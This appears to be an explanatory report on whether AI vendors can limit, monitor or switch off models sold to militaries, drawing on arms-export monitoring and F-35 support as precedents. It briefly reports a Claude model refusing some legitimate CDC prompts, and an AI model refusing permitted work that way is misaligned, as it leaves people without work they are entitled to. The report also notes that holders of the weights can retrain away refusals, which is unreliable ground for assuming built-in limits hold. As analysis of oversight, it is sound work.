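# Should frontier AI vendors keep technical control over models sold to militaries?

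## What a seller can still control after a sale

Armed forces now buy advanced AI models from the private companies that make them, much as they buy aircraft and missiles. These companies, or vendors, can give up control of a model when they sell it, or they can keep some means of limiting, monitoring or stopping its use. Arms makers and the governments that license their exports have faced that choice for decades. The choice is newer for AI, and it raises the questions of whether vendors of the most capable models, known as frontier models, should keep technical control over what they sell to militaries and whether they can.

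A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made the question urgent in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it excludes the supplier from certain contracts. A federal judge in California struck it down in August (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026), but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

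Part of that disagreement was over the factual question of what Anthropic could still do to Claude once the Pentagon had it. For any vendor, that depends on where the model runs and which controls come with it.

### Where the model sits

A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it, for instance by training it on new examples. "Selling a model" can mean four things, and a different party holds the weights in each.

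With hosted access, the vendor keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and the customer sends requests over a network. Since every request passes through the vendor's systems, the vendor can record it, screen it with a classifier (a separate program that looks for forbidden uses), or close the account.

When a model is hosted in a government cloud, a cloud company, rather than the vendor, stores the weights and runs the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has separate data centres for classified US government work. In November 2025, its Secret-level region began to offer Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). AWS does not share customers' content or queries with the companies whose models it offers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California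 found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot access, change or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed.

A vendor can keep a larger role inside a classified cloud if the contract gives it one. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety software around the model. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't specify whose computers hold the weights.

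On an isolated classified network, the customer controls the machines, and they have no connection to the vendor. Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped for such networks, and it can run Gemini models. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that the product was authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions. The weights sit on storage that the customer controls, and Google relies largely on duties the customer accepts to protect them. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the customer must give only designated staff access to the models, report any breach, install each new software release within 30 days of notice and delete every copy when the subscription ends. Customers can also have Google operate the system.

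A vendor may deliver its models differently to different parts of one government. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has run OpenAI models on its own Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, since 2025 (NNSA, 2025). A government machine therefore holds a working copy of the weights, whereas OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon limits deployment to the cloud.

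The remaining possibility is a copy on a device in the field, such as a vehicle, a drone or a portable computer. Whichever unit carries the device holds the weights, and an enemy might get them if the device is lost. OpenAI excludes such "edge devices" from its Pentagon agreement because they could make autonomous lethal weapons possible. Size is also an obstacle for larger models. One Google product for customers' own premises runs Gemini 2.5 Flash on a server with eight graphics processors and six power supplies of 2,800 watts each. A small drone could not carry that server, although smaller models need far less hardware.

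That same Google product makes it harder to say who "holds" the weights, because the customer has the server but Google still decides whether the model runs. The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which hardware encryption shields even from the server's owner. The server must stay in constant contact with Google. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machine shuts down until the connection returns, according to Google Cloud. This is a commercial product, and because it needs a constant internet connection, it would not work in this form on an isolated military network.

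Some vendors give up control of their weights by publishing them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. One of them, Reflection, makes open-source AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. Little is known about how much control the eight companies have kept. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contractual guardrails.

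### Five forms of control

AI vendors can set contractual limits on use through a usage policy, which lists what a customer may not do with a model. The vendor relies on the buyer to comply and, if the buyer doesn't, can only sue or end the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit", and the company had no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI notes that it could terminate its own agreement if the government broke the terms, but a vendor has to learn of the breach first.

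Inspection means using visits or records to check whether the buyer keeps its promises. In the arms trade, the exporting government usually does this, and it is called end-use monitoring. The buyer has to allow the inspection, so inspection needs nearly as much cooperation as the promise it checks. An AI vendor could read usage logs or place its own people alongside the users. OpenAI plans to place engineers and safety researchers with security clearances alongside users at the Pentagon.

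A seller keeps control through dependence when the buyer continues to need its updates, data, parts or staff. For example, someone whose coffee machine takes only the maker's capsules depends on the maker. The seller can use this leverage without the buyer's cooperation, by withholding what the buyer needs, but loses it when the buyer finds another source.

It is hard to say how much a military depends on any one AI model. AWS advertises that agencies in its government cloud can switch between vendors' models by changing a single web address, a migration it calls "frictionless". Before the designation, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, estimated that removing Claude from Pentagon systems would take three months or more. Operators would have to rework the data they feed in and check that the replacement behaved as the military expected. The Pentagon later gave its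 units 180 days. AWS's claim is compatible with these longer periods, because connecting a new model is quick but learning to trust it in operations takes longer. However, a deployed model does not wear out like an aircraft engine, so the buyer can keep running it without the vendor's help, though it needs the vendor for the next model.

A built-in limit is a restriction inside the product that works without any action by the seller after delivery. For example, many electric bicycles have a motor that cuts out above a set speed. Such a limit does not depend on the buyer's cooperation as long as the buyer cannot remove it. The nearest equivalent in an AI model is a trained refusal, a learned tendency to decline certain requests. The refusal is part of the weights, so every copy of them includes it, but anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model, which can remove the refusal.

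Remote disabling, often called a "kill switch", stops or degrades a product or service from a distance after delivery. A bank does this when it blocks a stolen card. The seller does not need the buyer's cooperation, but it needs a channel to the product, which the buyer may be able to cut. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no such switch for models the Pentagon has deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The model on Google's connected server stops when contact with Google ends, so Google does not have to send a stop signal, and a customer who cuts the connection turns off its own model.

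### Four tests of a control

Four questions allow a comparison between controls on products as different as aircraft and AI models:

- Reach: does the control work after delivery?
- Visibility: can the seller see the use?
- Selectivity: can the control separate forbidden from permitted uses?
- Durability: does it survive a determined buyer, one with engineers, money and time?

Suppose a haulage firm leases a truck. The lease forbids driving faster than 90 kilometres an hour or crossing the border. The leasing company has fitted a speed limiter, a tracker and an immobiliser that it can trigger by radio, and only its own workshops have the software to service the engine.

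| Control on the truck | Reach | Visibility | Selectivity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease clause (promise) | Only through a court | None | As fine as the wording | Fails if the firm ignores it |
| Tracker (inspection) | Yes, within signal | Position and speed, but not cargo | Can reveal a border crossing, cannot prevent it | The firm can unplug it, though the silence is a warning |
| Workshop software (dependence) | Yes, at each service | A little, in the workshop | Poor: refusing service grounds the truck for every trip | Lasts until another garage can do the job |
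| Speed limiter (built-in limit) | Yes, always | None | Good for speed, useless for the border | A skilled mechanic can remove it |
| Immobiliser (remote disabling) | Yes, within signal | None | Poor: it stops every trip | Fails if the firm blocks the signal |

None of these passes all four tests. The limiter comes close for speeding, but it also slows a driver rushing an injured colleague to hospital, because it cannot detect why someone is speeding. AI safeguards have a similar problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

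The tracker and the immobiliser work better together, because the leasing company can see the truck cross the border and then stop it. Both need a signal, and a firm that intends to smuggle will block it. A law-abiding firm also has good reason to object, because a false alarm could strand its truck on a motorway.

A seller has no remote access to a model on an isolated network. The seller can still exercise control through the license terms, maintenance and updates, and restrictions built into the model, plus any site visits the buyer allows.

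### Whose military is the seller limiting?

Discussions of vendor control often run together two relations that differ in law and in politics.

When a vendor limits its own government, both sides live under the same constitution and can meet in the same courts, as they did when Anthropic sued the Pentagon. But the customer is also part of the state that regulates the vendor, and has powers no ordinary customer has. Before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Such limits also raise the question of who has the authority to decide, because elected leaders answer to voters for what the armed forces do and a company does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that the Pentagon, "not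 private companies, makes military decisions", while refusing to supply Claude for two particular uses.

In the other case, a vendor or an exporting state limits a foreign military. The buyer is a sovereign government that never agreed to follow the seller's laws, and it mainly fears that another country could interfere with its defence. The vendor and the exporting state may also want different things. The state can refuse to license a sale that the vendor wants to make, and the vendor can refuse customers whom the state has not told it to drop. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had designated as Chinese military companies.

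A vendor can sell the same product to its own government and to a foreign one. Shirodkar's announcement of Google's system for US Secret and Top Secret work included an endorsement from HTX, the technology agency of Singapore's home affairs ministry. HTX is a police and civil-defence customer rather than a military one, but a foreign army could buy on similar terms. That would change the questions about who may limit whom, even with the same software.

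Nearly all the precedents from the arms trade involve foreign buyers. The exporting government sets the conditions, sends the inspectors and decides whether to withhold parts, while the manufacturer mostly carries out that policy. The government can also back its conditions with alliances, sanctions and the prospect of future sales, which a company on its own can seldom match. The precedents are good evidence on technical questions, such as whether a buyer's engineers can remove a limit. The answer does not depend on who ordered the limit, so it can carry over to a vendor selling to its own government. But the precedents are weak evidence on whether a private company is entitled to restrict its own government, or could hold out if that government retaliated.

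## Promises about use and the inspections that check them

When the US government sells a weapon to another government, the two sign a letter of offer and acceptance, in which the buyer makes promises about the weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three ways the buyer can break these promises in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). A purpose violation is using the weapon for something the agreement doesn't allow. A transfer violation is passing it to someone the US government has not approved. A security violation is failing to keep it safe.

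The main statute behind these promises is the Arms Export Control Act. If an agreement doesn't specify permitted purposes, the Act's list applies, which includes internal security, legitimate self-defence and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A buyer can justify many uses under those terms, because most governments at war say they are defending themselves.

On paper, a buyer loses its eligibility for further sales if the President or Congress finds that it committed a substantial violation. A violation can be substantial because of the quantity of arms involved or the gravity of the consequences. The President can allow cash sales to continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm US security, unless Congress passes a resolution against the buyer. The State Department must tell Congress promptly when a substantial violation may have occurred, and immediately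 when an unauthorised transfer has occurred.

Since 1996, Congress has required the executive branch to run a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that buyers keep all three kinds of promise, including the one about purpose.

### Two inspection programmes

Which department does the checking depends on how the buyer got the weapon. If a company sold it directly to a foreign customer under an export licence, the State Department is responsible for the checks and runs them through a programme called Blue Lantern. The policy office of State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls manages that programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). If the US government itself transferred the weapon, the Pentagon runs the checks through a programme called Golden Sentry.

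A Blue Lantern check examines a transaction. Officials pick licence applications case by case, using about 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar end user or a request for especially sensitive goods. They can check before granting the licence, before shipment or after delivery. They try to confirm that the foreign company exists, that the order is genuine and that the goods reached the right place. State has no annual quota for checks.

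Under Golden Sentry, Pentagon staff at US embassies monitor US-supplied equipment at two levels. For routine monitoring, they must observe at least one item, or group of items, each quarter, and they often do so while visiting a base on other business. Enhanced monitoring covers a list of sensitive equipment, including Javelin and Stinger missiles, advanced air-to-air missiles and portable night vision devices. Staff record every item by serial number when it arrives, then return each year to check all the serial numbers again and assess the security of the storage site. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

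| | Blue Lantern | Golden Sentry, routine | Golden Sentry, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Company sales under licence | Most government transfers | Listed sensitive items |
| Inspectors | State Department | Pentagon staff at the embassy | Pentagon staff at the embassy |
| Frequency | Case by case | At least one observation a quarter | Every item, every year |
| Can confirm | The customer and the order are genuine, and the goods arrived | The buyer still has the item observed | Each item is present and the store is secure |

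Golden Sentry's two levels of monitoring differ widely. According to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of monitoring in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, embassy staff completed one routine check by looking at a social media post of a US-supplied aircraft taking on Covid-19 vaccines. They completed another by watching five helicopters fly past at an Independence Day celebration.

### What Blue Lantern finds

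In the 2025 fiscal year, the State Department began Blue Lantern checks on more than 390 export authorisations or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases, 27% of them unfavourably, according to a summary of State's annual report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The unfavourable share was more than a third in 2024. In 2022 it was 30% (67 of 226 closed checks), the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported.

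Officials choose to check cases that already look doubtful, partly with a watch list of about 295,000 names. The unfavourable share should therefore be higher than it would be in a random sample, and it doesn't show how often arms buyers cheat. The regional figures are also based on very few cases. South and Central Asia's unfavourable share rose from 16.7% to 50% in one year, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about sixteen.

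The most common reason for an unfavourable result was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In 29 cases officials had derogatory information or judged the foreign party unreliable, in 20 they could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Another five cases involved insecure storage. Use of a weapon for a forbidden purpose was not among these leading reasons.

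If a party refuses an inspection, the State Department can deny the licence, remove the party from a licence already approved, or add it to the watch list. These penalties give officials leverage over a customer who is still waiting for the goods, but much less over one who already has them and wants nothing further.

### Keeping count in a war

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 closed the US embassy in Kyiv just as the United States and its partners began sending thousands of items that required enhanced monitoring. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) examined whether staff had followed the monitoring rules. As of 2 June 2023, serial-number inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive equipment, or 59%. The causes included too few staff, limits on their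 movement within Ukraine and weak controls on the database. Until December 2022 the Pentagon also had no procedure for enhanced monitoring in a war zone.

A missile can be overdue for inventory without being missing, and the evaluation did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted weapons. The overdue share had also fallen by 27 percentage points since February 2023.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that 12% of items were overdue in May 2024, down from 60% in June 2023, even though the total value of the items had grown to $2.61 billion. Much of the improvement came from Ukraine's own armed forces, which counted the equipment and reported the results, as the new war-zone procedure allowed. This was a sensible response to a shortage of inspectors, but it meant that Ukraine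 was partly inspecting itself, which would work poorly with a buyer that had something to hide. The follow-up also found that 30% of the weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries had no inventory data.

The Pentagon's monitoring of sensitive equipment in Israel worsened during the war in Gaza. By November 2024, it had records for only 44% of the items that needed enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war, according to Noury's (2025) *Defense News* report on the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). US staff also could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment. The Jerusalem Post reported that travel restrictions and staff shortages had stopped many of the on-site inspections, and that the auditors did not take incomplete monitoring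 as a sign that Israel had misused the weapons.

War explains only some of the monitoring failures. In Iraq, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the responsible US office had skipped annual inventories and site inspections and had failed to report a violation. Its monitoring manager changed every six months, so the office repeatedly lost knowledge of the problems. In El Salvador, which was not at war, embassy staff monitored only 35 of 303 sensitive items because they wrongly believed that the other 268 did not need enhanced checks.

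All these failures concern counting, and the Ukrainian figures suggest that the Pentagon could fix most of them with enough staff and a better database. But more inspectors would do less to show how a buyer uses its weapons.

### Location and use

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme checks whether recipients still have their equipment and protect it properly. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2022 that they had not designed the programme to verify how recipients use the equipment. Officials relied mainly on reports from third parties to learn of misuse, and they had not considered looking into some of the reports that GAO had found.

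This falls short of the Arms Export Control Act, which calls for reasonable assurance about purpose as well as custody. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry provides that assurance, and the Pentagon agreed. Three years later, in December 2025, officials said they were still working with the State Department on a study, according to GAO.

The limitation arises because inspectors record whether a missile has been fired, but not its target. If an inspector finds the missile in its container, the buyer has not fired it. If it is gone and the buyer reports firing it in combat, the inspector can update the database. US staff in Israel kept recording such notifications during the war.

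The war in Yemen exposed gaps in how the US checks buyers' use of its equipment. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received at least $54.6 billion in military support through the Pentagon between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). Both countries were fighting in Yemen, and there were many reports of harm to civilians. Yet the State Department could not give GAO evidence that it had investigated possible unauthorised use of US equipment by either country.

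The State Department disputed this. Its comptroller replied that the department had supplied documents showing oversight of any US arms involved in attacks that harmed civilians, but the documents did not change the auditors' conclusion, WTOP (2022) reported. Officials at US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, said they did not know how Pentagon staff in the two countries would get the information needed to determine whether US weapons had hit anything other than legitimate targets.

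In February 2021 President Biden announced an end to US support for offensive operations in Yemen, including relevant arms sales. In written answers to questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the government said it made the decision because it was concerned about civilian casualties and wanted to help end the war. It could act on that concern without an inspector establishing that the use of a particular bomb had broken an agreement.

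Outside information also matters in less famous cases. The Pentagon's list of potential violations contained 158 incidents in February 2025. Embassy staff detected many of them. Twelve came to light through the news or social media, 15 through the buyers' own reports and two through intelligence, according to GAO.

### Jeeps outside the embassy

Misuse was unusually visible in Guatemala. Between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave the country 220 Jeeps for joint police and army task forces that fought drug trafficking near its borders. On 31 August 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven of the Jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the US embassy in Guatemala City and then parked in front of the commission's headquarters.

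Nobody needed an inspection to discover this. A Guatemalan official denied that the Jeeps' patrol was connected to the commission and said the Jeeps had gone out to protect "different justice and security entities". After a policy review, the Pentagon concluded that Guatemala had repeatedly misused the vehicles. In February 2019 the Pentagon stopped giving the task forces equipment and training, and it held back 38 more Jeeps, worth almost $3 million, that were already in the country.

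Officials said they had no authority to take back the 220 Jeeps already delivered. In May 2022 they asked Guatemala to move the task forces' Jeeps to the army. Guatemala agreed, but had not done so by July.

GAO found that US agencies had reviewed at least five allegations about the Jeeps but had at first recorded only one in their tracking documents. Neither the Pentagon nor State opened a formal investigation. The Jeeps came from a counter-narcotics programme outside Golden Sentry, so each department considered the investigation someone else's responsibility. The case shows that a seller can know about a breach, object to it and cut off future supplies while the buyer keeps the goods. It is not evidence that Golden Sentry's inspections fail, because they did not cover the Jeeps.

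The Pentagon has since closed part of this gap. By June 2026, its handbook told staff to work with the State Department to identify who should investigate when such equipment is involved.

### Pakistan's F-16s

The United States monitors Pakistan's F-16 fighters much more closely than most exported weapons. It keeps contractor-staffed technical security teams in Pakistan to watch the aircraft around the clock.

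On 27 February 2019, a day after Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan, the two air forces fought over Kashmir and Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21. India displayed fragments of an AMRAAM, a US-made air-to-air missile, as proof that Pakistan had used F-16s, the only aircraft in its fleet that carried the missile. Pakistan first denied using F-16s and later said it could use any aircraft in self-defence. The US government said it was seeking more information.

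Counting Pakistan's F-16s could settle whether India had shot one down, as it claimed. *Foreign Policy* magazine reported in April, citing two unnamed US defence officials, that a US count had found none missing. But the count could not show whether Pakistan had broken its promises by using F-16s against India. Even proof that an F-16 had fired the missile would have left open whether Pakistan was acting in legitimate self-defence, which the Arms Export Control Act permits.

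The United States responded mildly. In July 2019 it approved a possible $125 million sale that would continue the monitoring with 60 contractors. In August Andrea Thompson, a senior State Department official, wrote to the head of Pakistan's air force to complain that Pakistan had moved F-16s and their missiles to bases the United States had not approved. The letter did not directly address the air battle, according to *U.S. News & World Report*, which revealed it that December.

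An incident in GAO's 2025 report fits this account, although GAO does not name the country. The State Department confirmed that a partner had moved US-supplied fighter jets to unapproved bases and flown them from there. It treated this as a security violation and wrote to the partner. Even with resident monitors, the formal complaint was about where the aircraft were.

### What follows a breach

Pakistan received a letter, but for many other incidents it's hard to establish whether there was any response. The State Department is responsible for investigating potential violations, and GAO reviewed how it handled those that arose between January 2019 and February 2025. The review covered transfers between governments, not the commercial sales that Blue Lantern checks.

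Of the 158 incidents on the Pentagon's list, 105 were closed and 53 were open. The State Department had known about 23 of the open ones for more than three years. For 76 incidents, nearly half, the list had no information on the status or findings of State's investigation. One entry concerned US equipment, including an anti-tank missile, that an adversary had obtained. The list showed the case as closed, but the responsible official said he had not investigated it.

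State reported three violations to Congress in those six years. Two involved vehicles held by a hostile armed group, and the third involved equipment the buyer had not properly secured. State judged none of them substantial, so none led to the Act's main penalty.

GAO also studied 12 incidents closely, choosing them for variety rather than as a representative sample. US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners while those incidents were under investigation. A potential violation can be as small as the wrong lock on a storeroom door, so stopping every sale over one would make little sense. The missing paperwork is stronger evidence of a problem than the sales are. The State Department could document findings or actions for only two of the 12 incidents, so officials considering a new sale could not readily look up how the buyer had behaved before.

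In one of those two, the Pentagon had reported that a partner might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State found no violation, because the letter of offer and acceptance had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. It told the embassy to clarify the requirements. Vague wording in an AI usage policy would cause the same difficulty, even if the vendor could check compliance.

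Breaches sometimes have consequences. After one transfer violation, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. But the officials who work most closely with a buyer have reasons to keep a problem quiet. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report poorly secured night vision devices, for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. Embassy staff in four countries said they might first try to fix a security problem with the partner before reporting it. This may well fix the problem sooner, but it also keeps the incident out of the record.

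### Why monitor at all?

These audits offer little reassurance that monitoring prevents the misuse of weapons, but much of the system has the narrower aim of keeping sensitive technology away from adversaries. The Pentagon puts an item on the enhanced list if it contains such technology, is easy to divert or could do serious damage in the wrong hands. A rival that gets hold of an advanced missile can take it apart and learn how to defeat it. Checking serial numbers, locks and seals makes sense against that danger, because the inspector mostly needs to know where the weapon is.

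Monitoring can also deter illicit sales, because an officer thinking about selling a crate of Stingers has to expect that someone will look for their serial numbers within the year. Inventories also catch losses, and GAO heard of one that revealed missing night vision devices. Blue Lantern checks can stop a sale to a doubtful customer before any weapon leaves the United States, which is far easier than recovering it later.

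Ukraine offers the most encouraging evidence. After more than four years of war, the Pentagon had found no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused US-supplied weapons there, according to the Special Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine reported its losses, all of which occurred in combat. But the US government doesn't count battlefield capture as illicit diversion, so Russia may still have obtained some of the equipment.

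It is also hard to say how much of this good record is due to the monitoring. Ukraine needed its weapons at the front and depended on further deliveries, so it had strong reasons to safeguard them with or without inspectors. A less cooperative buyer would be a better test of deterrence but would also be more likely to restrict access. Several embassy teams told GAO that partners' restrictions or security concerns had kept them away from storage sites. The Intercept (2025) concluded that control needs sustained, well-funded checks even when the partner wants to cooperate.

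US policy may be moving towards fewer checks. In February 2026 a White House executive order gave the Pentagon 90 days to develop clear criteria for which weapons require enhanced monitoring. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, concluded that the order's changes to arms-transfer rules mostly implied less regulation. A shorter list of these weapons could still improve security if it let embassy staff spend their limited time on the most dangerous items. The Pentagon's inspector general had already recommended a review of the list in 2023, when the backlog in Ukraine was most visible.

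## Aircraft that depend on the seller's software, data and parts

Guatemala could keep driving its Jeeps after the United States stopped supplying more, because a Jeep needs little that only the seller can provide. The buyer of a modern fighter depends on the seller for much more, which lets the seller keep control.

When the seller withholds support, the product gradually becomes less useful as parts wear out and data go out of date. Unlike a kill switch, this requires no signal or hidden device. The buyer can often see the dependence before signing the contract.

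The F-35, a stealth fighter built by the US company Lockheed Martin, is the best-known example. Lockheed Martin says twenty countries have signed on to the programme. The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office manages support for both American and foreign operators.

### What an F-35 needs after delivery

Each F-35 carries a mission data file that describes the radars and surface-to-air missiles its pilot may meet and how to counter them, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The aircraft uses the file to identify radar signals and plot a route on which the enemy is least likely to detect it. One US squadron commander said that an F-35 lacking these files would be little more than a "very pretty" and rather noisy aeroplane (Tortorano, *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*, 2015).

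These files go out of date quickly. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the London defence think tank RUSI, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that Russia alone operates more than 40 kinds of military radar, whose signals regularly change from week to week or month to month (*The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025). To keep up, a country has to record the changed signal, work out which radar produced it, and write a response into the file. Bronk thought that small buyers such as Czechia or Switzerland could not collect the data in time and would do better to rely on the Americans.

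Three laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida support the foreign operators' files. The US Air Force's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* lists their staff. In the laboratory that Britain and Australia share, 40 British and 20 Australian military personnel work with 30 Americans. In the one that Norway and Italy share, 15 people from those countries work with 35 Americans. The third has 40 Americans and serves all the other foreign customers. The foreign customers pay the whole cost, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. US citizens must also perform certain functions to protect American technology. Foreign staff can still do much of the programming, and Italy has completed a file on its own, though at Eglin.

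A computer network on the ground, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), keeps the maintenance records and handles orders for parts. Since 2020 the Pentagon has been upgrading it into a successor, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The network also sends mission data to the aircraft and receives the intelligence the aircraft gathers in flight, according to *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an analysis by the defence news site TWZ. In the original network, each squadron had a server that connected to a national server, and there was one main hub for the entire world (Defense News, 2016).

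ALIS does not lock the aircraft. Its parts records were often wrong, so it sometimes indicated that a jet should stay on the ground when the crew knew it was safe. GAO found in 2020 that squadron leaders sometimes flew anyway.

F-35 operators share a worldwide pool of spare parts managed by the prime contractor, according to GAO. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) states that the US government holds title to any part that is not installed on an aircraft, under a decision the programme made in 2012. Many of the electronic components come in sealed boxes, and TWZ reports that operators have to send these to designated facilities because nobody in the user's country knows how to repair them.

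Buyers also wait for new software. Bronk told the Lords that Block 4, a package of new capabilities, was running five to six years late for every country in the programme. Air Force officials told GAO that software delays had left some new American F-35s unable to perform any mission when the programme accepted them in 2025. Even a buyer on excellent terms with the United States can therefore go years without updates.

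The US armed forces depend on Lockheed Martin too. The company has kept key rights to the technical data that mechanics need for repairs. GAO found that US maintainers lack these data and so cannot fix significant corrosion without the contractor's help. The Pentagon has often failed to get the data because of the price and slow negotiations. In 2014, GAO recommended a long-term plan for intellectual property. The Pentagon agreed but has still not fully carried out the recommendation.

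Lockheed Martin has technical leverage over its own government, which is rare in the arms trade. The problems GAO describes are with maintenance and cost, and its audit does not report that the company has tried to limit which missions US forces fly. The US government decides whether to cut off a foreign operator.

### What would fail, and when

The United States has never cut off a country that was already flying F-35s, so the effects of doing so are partly estimated. In 2016, Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, who then ran the programme, said the aircraft could fly for at least 30 days without ALIS, according to Fortune. Defense News reported the same year that a squadron could store its data for about 30 days without connecting to its national server.

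Neither statement means that the jets would stop flying after 30 days. The second is about a squadron losing contact with its own country's server, whereas a US cut-off would break the link between that country and the global hub. Both also describe the system as it was ten years ago.

| Time after a cut-off | What would fail | Documented | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Deliveries of new parts and mission data stop, but the jets can still fly | Squadrons could work offline for about 30 days under ALIS | How well the newer network would cope |
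| Months | Jets wait for parts, crews strip some aircraft to repair others, and threat data go out of date | Parts shortages already ground jets | How fast the fleet would shrink |
| Years | Sealed components go unrepaired and upgrades never arrive | Repairs need designated facilities and the contractor's data | That the whole fleet would become unusable |

The US fleet gives some idea of how quickly F-35s could deteriorate without American support. American F-35s had full access to that support, yet GAO found that the share of time in which they could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. Scarce parts, corrosion and late software all contributed. Units also keep few spare parts in stock, so any break in supply during a war would soon leave aircraft unusable, according to TWZ.

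Bronk estimates in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that a cut-off could degrade a fleet rapidly and ultimately make it "non-viable". He told the Lords that losing the software that supports maintenance could make the fleet very difficult to operate "in the medium term". He didn't say how many months either outcome would take. Iran's long use of American F-14s without American support is a reason to be cautious about the gloomiest predictions.

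### The kill-switch rumour

After the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in early 2025, news outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain asked whether it could also switch off its allies' F-35s. TWZ collected the official replies. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said on 5 March, "We have no indication that this is possible." The Swiss defence department said two days later that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin then sent journalists a message pointing to both statements.

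The Joint Program Office then said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two allies were by then publicly reconsidering their future fighter needs.

The rumour is probably false. Everyone who issued these denials had either sold or bought the aircraft, so they had reasons to be reassuring. But Bronk, who had done neither, also told the International Relations and Defence Committee that, as far as he could gather, no such switch exists. He pointed out that an enemy who discovered one could use it against America's own F-35s, so it would be odd for the Pentagon to build one in. TWZ found no evidence of a switch either.

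In these denials, nobody claimed that a country could keep its F-35s fully effective if the United States stopped sending data and parts. The Joint Program Office also said that "well-established agreements" ensure that operators can sustain their aircraft, but the seller can break those agreements. Vansina mentioned that the programme relies on worldwide logistical support. The Swiss acknowledged that they could be completely independent only if they developed the system and its components entirely in Switzerland.

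Bronk thinks this is the wrong thing for Europeans to worry about. If the United States wanted to stop an ally from defending itself, it would presumably also withhold munitions, electronic warfare help and satellite access, and most European countries could not fight a serious war without those. Bronk makes a good argument about which gaps to fill first, and takes for granted that the F-35's dependence is real.

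Sophy Antrobus, an airpower researcher at King's College London, told the Lords that it is in nobody's interest to shut a partner out of the F-35 programme. Britain makes about 15% of each aircraft and other partners make parts too, so she argued that the system would not work properly if any of them left. Turkey's experience counts against this argument, because Turkish companies were major subcontractors for years and the programme still removed them from its supply chain and carried on.

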